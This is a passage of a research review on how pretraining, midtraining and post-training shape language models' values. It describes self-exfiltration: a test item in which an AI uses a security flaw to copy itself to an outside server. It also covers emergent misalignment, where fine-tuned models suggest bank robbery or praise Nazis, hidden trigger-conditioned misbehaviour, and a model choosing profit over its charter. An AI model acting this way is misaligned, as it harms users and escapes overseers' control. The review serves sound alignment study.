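The difference between the models remained after they all went through the same post-training, which consisted of about two million conversations followed by preference optimisation. The post-trained figures above come from tests whose prompt called the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In those tests, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had aligned stories throughout. When the prompt called the model only a helpful assistant, the figures were 40% and 14%.

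Oddly, the model trained on misaligned stories throughout chose the misaligned action 21% of the time after post-training, less often than the model that never trained on the added stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it early on, because post-training has a clearer target. This would fit other studies of toxic text that they cite, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of story produced a rate of about 42% when it was added only late in training. The model trained on misaligned stories throughout had also become much less misaligned at the start of midtraining, while it was still training on them, and the researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain this. Because of the cost, they trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs could explain these results.

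They also conclude that midtraining alone gives most of the benefit of aligned stories. With the longer prompt, midtraining reduces misaligned choices from 34% to 14%, which is about 80% of the full benefit (a drop to 9%). With no prompt about being an assistant, midtraining gives only about half the benefit, and adding the stories at the very end works better. A developer could still reasonably prefer the late methods, because they don't require training a new model from the start.

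Ordinary training can produce similar scores without any of these stories. With the longer prompt, OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Allen Institute model tested for comparison, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time, and OLMo 3 7B did so 13.3% of the time. These results show that pretraining on the web doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate after post-training. But because both models had different data and much more training, the comparison can't show which part of their training was responsible.

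The effect of the stories was narrow in other ways. The base models hardly differed on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished assistants on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and aligned stories gave no consistent protection. The researchers also tried gentler texts, including public-domain novels rewritten with admirable AIs added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These novels worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. That is disappointing for the proposal by Marks and colleagues to add stories about admirable AIs, though a larger model might learn more from them.

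The effective documents closely resembled the test. Even the held-out questions had the same author, Claude Opus 4.5, and the same form. In many of the published examples, the aligned option ends by admitting a drawback ("even though...") while the misaligned one ends with an excuse ("since..."). A model could learn to associate AIs with the first kind of sentence. That would count as a tendency, but it might not affect what the model does when it isn't given a list of options.

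### Comments from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put values into the pretraining text by adding comments from the future assistant instead of stories about AIs. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant to follow, and had a language model use it to write first-person comments on web documents. They inserted each comment partway through its document, after a marker that introduces the assistant. About 10% of the documents got a comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text.

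The researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with the comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, in both stages, or in neither. They then trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant expressed the same principles. In one test, each question had four options, only one of which complied with the constitution. Another test used dilemmas in which at least one choice was risky, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial so that patients could keep getting the drug.

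| Result at the end of each stage | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the constitution, comments throughout | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| Correct on the constitution, no comments | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Reduction in risky choices from comments | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

The prompts changed between the two stages, so the scores before and after post-training aren't directly comparable, but the gaps between models are. Before post-training, the gap on the constitution was small enough to be chance. Most of the benefit of the comments appeared only after post-training, even though all the models had the same post-training. The one clear exception was a model that got comments throughout and again in midtraining, whose risky choices fell from 67.1% to 56.9% during midtraining. The same midtraining had little effect on a model without the earlier comments.

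Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that their base models were already far apart. Their documents described what AIs do, and their prompts said that the model was an AI. Minder and colleagues gave their base models the questions as plain text, which may not have called up the persona they had attached to the marker. If it didn't, the models could have had quite different alignment priors for the assistant while giving similar answers in whatever voice the plain text suggested.

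The benefit also depended on the conversations used in post-training. When the researchers kept the users' questions but replaced the assistant's answers with ordinary ones, the comments no longer gave the same advantage on risky choices. They attribute this to a lack of "persona binding", in which post-training attaches the assistant to the persona that pretraining created. They also retrained the assistant without any of the conversations that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with comments throughout still cited that article, on average 21% as often as when it was trained on all the conversations. The model without comments never cited it, since it had no other way to learn that the article existed.

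The size of the training run mattered too. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points. Negative results from small models may therefore not hold for larger ones, although two sizes are not enough to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

The researchers also used the dilemmas to work out how each finished assistant ranked sixteen values. The 3-billion-parameter model without comments ranked learning and creativity highest, and privacy and freedom lowest. The version with comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Nobody had chosen the first ranking, and the constitution that guided that model's post-training mentions neither learning nor creativity. The model without comments therefore already had some priorities before post-training began.

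The study therefore shows a weakness in testing base models for neutrality. Two base models can give nearly the same answers and still become noticeably different assistants after the same further training. This difference matters because developers are the main users of base models, even if it isn't visible in the base models' own output.

### Documents and conversations about animals

Developers more often teach values through example conversations than through documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared the two methods in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They chose compassion for animals as the value to teach because existing safety training rarely deals with it. Their documents looked like institutional reports and claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. Their conversations contained questions about animals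 and compassionate answers.

They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on each kind of data, and scored their answers to 26 questions about situations that affect animals. They then trained both copies further on conversations unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated conversations afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
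| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but that advantage was gone after 5,000 unrelated conversations. By the end, both models scored higher than they had after 2,500 conversations, so unrelated training doesn't simply erase compassion, at least as this test measures it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh started this experiment from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, not the base model, so the comparison is weaker evidence about pretraining than the word "midtraining" in the title suggests. They think the order of training may explain why their effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted. The two sets of data were also unequal in size, with 5.12 million tokens about compassion in the documents and only 0.19 million in the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have favoured answers that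 resembled its own writing.

They ran one related experiment on the base version of Llama. Training it on documents that linked compassion to AI assistants made it more compassionate than training it on documents that praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. This supports the idea of an alignment prior for a particular persona, since a general change in attitudes to animals would not depend on whether the documents mentioned AI. But ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion here too.

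### Larger models and harder tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether the results of *Alignment Pretraining* hold in a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from the earlier study, another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. They left out safety training, since it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

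On the original two-option questions, the models ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On most open-ended chat tests, these two models behaved similarly, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither set of documents. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average score.

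The basic result replicated, but only in settings similar to the documents. The chat results also raise a problem for the explanation that a model imitates the AIs in its training text, because misaligned documents should then make it worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model. In that case pretraining text would still have changed how the model behaves, but not by giving it a character to copy. The experiment used only one kind of document and added it after pretraining, so using more documents or adding them earlier might have had a larger effect.

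*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily later data can override such documents. The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and gave it one of two motives, either following a charter of rules or maximising profit. They midtrained their largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In test cases where the motives conflicted, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

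The fine-tuning data alone could not have caused these very strong effects, since it was the same for both models. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports a similar result: two models with identical fine-tuning generalised to different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. In a related test, Anthropic found that AI agents misbehaved less when 41 million tokens of such documents were added to their training than with fine-tuning alone. This held at every amount of fine-tuning it tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

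But when Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the other motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model's preference for profit fell to 46%. The persona selection model, which treats fine-tuning as evidence about which persona is speaking, makes this less surprising. Suppose midtraining leaves the odds at nine to one in favour of the charter. Examples that both motives predict equally well can't change those odds, however many there are. But if each conflicting example is twice as likely under the profit motive, four of them move the odds to 9:16, making the charter the less likely motive. Real models don't update this neatly, but the calculation shows why a prior can be decisive when later training fits both motives equally well, and why it can become nearly irrelevant once some examples favour one of them.

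The charter model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, even while choosing profit in its work. Multiple-choice questions about what an AI would do could miss a change like that. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. In a smaller model, they raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

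The fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. They had less effect when they only described those two rules and didn't show anyone following them. So documents alone can extend a model's behaviour beyond its fine-tuning examples, but in this test they did so unreliably.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants pick up traits from human characters in the stories they are fine-tuned on. In some of those stories, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after someone insults them, and the assistant learned to do the same. The study used fine-tuning, not pretraining, but it suggests that removing text about AI from pretraining data would still leave plenty of text from which a model could learn how an assistant might behave.

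### A setting with no neutral position

The experiments refute the claim that pretraining leaves a model without leanings regardless of the text used. With the same model design and training method but different pretraining text, Tice and colleagues produced some base models that chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time and others that chose it more than 73% of the time. Ordinary web text produced a rate between these, and there is no reason to treat that rate as neutral.

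An instrumentalist can still reasonably reply that somebody wrote the stories to change the model, so adding them to pretraining was just an earlier way of training it to behave. Whether a trait that developers put in on purpose counts as an embodied value depends on the account of embodiment, but either way the value came from a person with a purpose. A better test of the instrumentalist's view is the effect of text that nobody chose for its values, which the comparison between ordinary and filtered web text measures. The difference there was smaller, and guessing may account for part of it. The large effects show that unplanned text could produce a strong lean, because training doesn't depend on why a document is there, but they don't show that it usually has.

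Removing the text doesn't produce a neutral model either. The filtered base model chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one, but it scored higher on narcissism and other dark personality traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was answering closer to chance. Even a score of exactly 50% wouldn't be neutral, any more than an even split on slavery would be. For example, one question asks whether the AI should report a security flaw or use it to copy itself to an outside server.

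The results also count against the strong substantive theory, at least for this tendency. If learning to predict text inherently made a model misaligned, changing 1% of the text should not have made so much difference. The results fit Feenberg's view better, since developers who kept the training method but changed the text got a model with different leanings. On that view, leaving the web text unchanged is also a design choice, even if nobody makes it deliberately.

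It is uncertain how far this extends to other leanings. Pretraining data contains comparatively few sources on how an AI assistant behaves, so a small amount of new text may have an unusually large effect on the assistant persona. People have been writing about welfare, religion and the family for much longer, so it might take far more than 1% of the tokens to change what a base model tends to write about these subjects.

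## How much of a model's values comes from post-training?

Post-training can change a model's positions on subjects such as immigration within the first tenth of a fine-tuning run. This is the best evidence for the instrumentalist view that values enter a model when someone trains it to behave in a certain way. But researchers who look inside post-trained models, or train them further, find that much of what the base model learned is still there.

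### Conversations that nobody chose for their politics

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. It started with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, filtered out the purely factual ones, and kept 550 questions on 11 topics. One question is whether we should "close the gates and stop immigration". At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The paper defines a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities.

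They report two numbers for each stance. The drift magnitude is the stance's probability after a stage of training minus its probability before. The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability nears its highest or lowest point.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on one of two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca consists of machine-written instructions and responses. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. Yet training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive one by 15. These shifts match the datasets, since about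 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two standard collections of preferred and rejected responses. They conclude that this stage changed the models' values very little. The DPO results fit that conclusion, since DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they tabulate for UltraFeedback. But SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, raised support on climate change by 27 points, nearly twice as much as Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

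One explanation for the small changes is that the two responses in a standard pair usually take the same position and differ mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supportive responses as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, hardly changed it, because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When they weakened that penalty, PPO changed the model's values more. So preference training can change values considerably when the paired responses take opposing positions.

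Much larger models show something similar. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two sets of models scored very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat at programming and 50,000 real user prompts, so the later stages, including reinforcement learning, seem to have added little. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes how the same team used midtraining documents and example conversations to give Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits. The conversations worked even in situations unlike the ones they contained.

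These studies show that supervised fine-tuning matters more than the training that follows it. They can't compare it with pretraining, because every model in them started from ordinary pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. When Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining text and kept post-training the same, the models still differed afterward. Each kind of experiment measures only the effect of what it varies, so there may be no fixed share of a model's values that comes from each stage.

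The starting point in *Value Drifts* is also uncertain. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so *Value Drifts* added "Response:" to each prompt, and GPT-4o had to place every output in one of the three categories, even if it was off topic. Some of the change early in training may therefore come from models learning to answer at all.

A model's values are also hard to trace back to particular fine-tuning examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing responses with an unwanted trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about the date, from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, a model fine-tuned on them may also acquire leanings that began in GPT-3.5's pretraining.

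### Partisan structure under balanced answers

If post-training replaced a base model's political leanings, little trace of them should remain inside the finished assistant. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for traces by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

The main instrument was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Earlier work had trained it on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republicans from Democrats. It worked best at the eighteenth of the model's 32 layers. Given one tweet from each party, it would rank the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. The probe's weights define a direction ω in the model's internal activity, so any text that produces activity h gets a partisan score:

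s = h · ω

Positive scores are on the Republican side. Tam gave both versions the same 84 unfinished sentences, mostly on politics, history and science, with a few on subjects such as cooking steak.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Post-training changed the text as well as the scores. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative foundation's own voice, and a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union in the voice of a member. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but also that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version described the organisations from an outsider's perspective and listed arguments on both sides. The base model therefore did not consistently take one political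 side, and post-training made its answers more neutral, as in the earlier comparisons.

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Five features responded to partisan content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on President Biden. They were occasionally active in the base model but inactive in the Instruct version on all 84 prompts. Tam also steered both versions by adding one of these features to their activity as they wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes with "a joke". With the progressive feature, it called them a moral imperative. The Instruct version gave a neutral description both times. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to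 the output.

"Cuts" seems too strong, because in the earlier work, pushing the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction did make it reverse its stance on some prompts, although not always in the expected way. Tam also points out that steering shifts the partisan score equally in both versions, but this can't show that the two models represent politics alike, because adding a given vector to h changes h · ω by the same amount whichever model h comes from.

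Another limitation is that the probe comes from the Instruct version, and Tam warns that its scores may not measure partisanship in the base model. The study gives good evidence that the finished assistant can still tell the parties apart, which suggests that it represents partisan values. The study gives weaker evidence that this ability came unchanged from the base model.

The probe's score can also reflect style rather than opinion. The Instruct version's average score was slightly Republican, although its text was balanced. About two thirds of that score was a constant that reflected the tweets used to build the autoencoder. Most of the remainder that Tam could explain came from a feature that responds to numbered points and cited statistics, which were more common in the Republican tweets.

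### Do models spring back?

Fine-tuning a safe assistant on a small amount of harmful data can make it unsafe again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this with what they call elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining. They compare a model to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiff springs stretch a little and the weak ones stretch a lot. Large datasets act like stiff springs:

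size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If a model's pretraining corpus is 10,000 times the size of its alignment dataset, a little further training after alignment should worsen its fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the corpus.

To test whether a model resists alignment, the researchers saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained an earlier version on answers by a later one, and a later version on answers by an earlier one. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier for any model to predict.

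In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples performed best at first, but their performance fell fastest before the decline slowed. Performance fell more steeply in larger models and in versions of one small model pretrained on more text. The researchers interpret this as a rapid return to pretrained behaviour followed by resistance to moving beyond it.

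However, the negative examples push the model in the same direction as its supposed tendency to return to earlier behavior. A model trained on hostile reviews would write more hostile reviews even without that tendency. Training on text unrelated to reviews or safety would better distinguish the two explanations. The mathematical result also assumes that the model has learned from all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another.

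*Value Drifts* is also hard to reconcile with the idea that dataset size matters most, because a comparatively small set of conversations quickly changed a model's stances. Perhaps this happened because conversations with an assistant look different from most web text, so a model can learn new behaviour in them without fitting the rest of its training data much worse. A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), still uses elasticity to explain why some fine-tuning examples damage alignment more than others. It singles out the examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

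### An assistant made from consultants and coaches

Post-training might create the assistant persona from nothing, or might assemble it from characters the base model learned in pretraining. To find out, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models to play 275 roles, including an editor, a ghost and a swarm, in *The Assistant Axis*. For each role, they collected up to 1,200 answers and averaged the model's internal activity across the answers that fit the role. Then they looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

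In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour was close to the consultants' end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity in the other roles

To see whether this axis already meant something before post-training, they extracted it from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, more who were friendly and helpful, and fewer with a religious purpose.

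The base model responds to the axis by describing human professionals, so the axis cannot simply mean "AI assistant" in that model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mostly from helpful human characters and acquires other traits, such as being an AI, in post-training. The decrease in religious speakers is relevant to neutrality because post-training a model to be more helpful may also make it more secular, through associations it learned in pretraining, even though nobody asked for that.

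Lu and colleagues also ran Gemma's base model on answers that its post-trained version had written, and found nearly the same main directions as in the post-trained model. This is less convincing than the steering experiment, because both models were processing the same text. Answers written in the role of an editor differ from those written in the role of a ghost whichever model processes them, so the similarity could come from the text.

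They also found that a finished assistant can easily leave its role. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when users wanted help with programming, but moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when prompts assigned them a malicious persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Preventing the model's activity from moving too far from the assistant's end reduced harmful answers by almost 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability.

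*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits appear early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Of the post-training stages, DPO suppressed these traits the most. *Value Drifts* found the biggest change during supervised fine-tuning, but it measured political stances rather than character traits, so different stages may affect different kinds of values.

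### From bad car advice to bank robbery

A little fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model behaves on many unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

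In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the car advice suggested options such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect isn't just the loss of earlier safety training.

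The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed some of its pretraining data. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity increased most after the bad fine-tuning, and steered the model with each. One feature had an especially strong effect. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave much better. In web text, this "toxic persona" feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

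Their explanation matches the persona selection model, in which fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, and those characters' other vices then appear in other answers. The researchers also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. This supports the explanation because a reward is only a number, with far less information than a written example, so it would be surprising if it had taught the model a complete villainous character from scratch. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

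If these characters come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the text that produced them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains, along with accounts of domination and abuse. Steering with the strongest feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned. They could not check whether any particular document had been in the models' training data, because the developers haven't published that data.

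Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably produce a coherent misaligned assistant. Fine-tuning on conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced coherent misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the conversations came from random documents. Both the subject matter and its presentation as an assistant's reply therefore seem to matter, although the researchers can't tell whether the conversations worked because of their format or because a model wrote them. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant, much as Minder and colleagues propose for good personas.

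Wang and colleagues found that misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% of answers. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that such a result can be misleading. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models seemed fine on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original programming tasks, for example by asking for the answer as Python text.

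Training on a mix of good and bad data had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. Another model, trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, gave misaligned answers when asked about a fishing trip but not when asked about a road trip.

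The behaviour that survived in these experiments came from fine-tuning, which counts against the view that pretraining is uniquely durable. Later training seems able to hide behaviour learned in earlier training of any kind without removing it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) does cite studies in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove than those added later, so the effects of pretraining may last longer, but the difference looks like one of degree.

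### How both kinds of evidence can be right

In the earlier example of the student who cheated in an exam, post-training can change the model's answers while leaving its personas intact. Suppose it raises the strict persona's weight from 0.6 to 0.95 but doesn't change how often either persona says "yes" to reporting the friend. The forum prompt still favours the loyal persona as strongly as before.

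| Chance of "yes" | Question alone | Forum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 30% |
| After post-training | 87% | 68% |

Someone who measured stances as Bhatia and colleagues did would find a rise of 25 points, which post-training caused. But both personas came from pretraining, and someone who looked inside the model would find them unchanged. The forum prompt still lowers the finished model's answer by 19 points because the loyal persona is still available.

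The example also suggests how to recognise a value that post-training has added. Changing the weights on the personas can't raise "yes" above 90%, the strict persona's rate. If the finished model said "yes" 99% of the time, post-training must have altered a persona or created a new one. Nobody knows where these limits lie in a real model. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining, but this is hard to test because trillions of tokens of web text contain some trace of almost any value a developer might want.

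Researchers may also overlook values that post-training creates. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers search where it is easiest to look, because features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns afterwards. This is a serious concern for the studies of misalignment. Wang and colleagues built their autoencoder from pretraining data, and they say that longer post-training might require other tools. Vetter and colleagues likewise note that their method shows only which existing features become stronger or weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a coin-flip preference that its base model did not. Post-training may have created this preference, although it could also come from a persona that post-training made dominant.

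### Does longer reinforcement learning weaken the influence of pretraining?

Llama 3.1's post-training used no reinforcement learning, but Minder and colleagues report that some laboratories now use about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pretraining have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so it can produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't derived from human characters. They expect much longer post-training to make finished models less like their base models. But their impression, which they did not measure, is that their persona account predicted assistants' behaviour no worse during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

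*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measures models' ability at chess, not their values. It reports that as the total computing budget grows, the best use of it gives a larger share to reinforcement learning. But models that predicted their pretraining data better still tended to play better after reinforcement learning, and poorly pretrained models made limited gains from it.

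Pretraining keeps its influence partly because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 answers to each prompt, the behaviour will appear, and so can be rewarded, on only about 1.6% of prompts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* also cites evidence that when there are several ways to earn the reward, training on a model's own answers favours those closest to the starting model.

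The Gemini comparison is the most direct recent evidence about values. The production models mostly behaved like the versions with only supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not greatly change their values. But Google DeepMind warns that this may not be true of other companies' models or of future versions of Gemini. The moral dilemmas also used single prompts, which might miss changes that appear only during long tasks.

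Other results show that reinforcement learning can weaken or override a value, as it did with the charter in the shipping experiments by Baines and colleagues. Wang and colleagues made models malicious just by rewarding wrong answers. These results are compatible with the Gemini comparison if most of Gemini's rewards had little to do with the values Google tested. In that case, how much reinforcement learning weakens the values learned in pretraining may depend less on how long the training lasts than on whether the model has to give up a value to earn the reward.

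To settle the question, researchers would have to give base models pretrained on different text the same long course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's replication of *Alignment Pretraining* ran a similar experiment, but it added the documents after pretraining, and the differences that remained after reinforcement learning were mainly on questions that resembled those documents.
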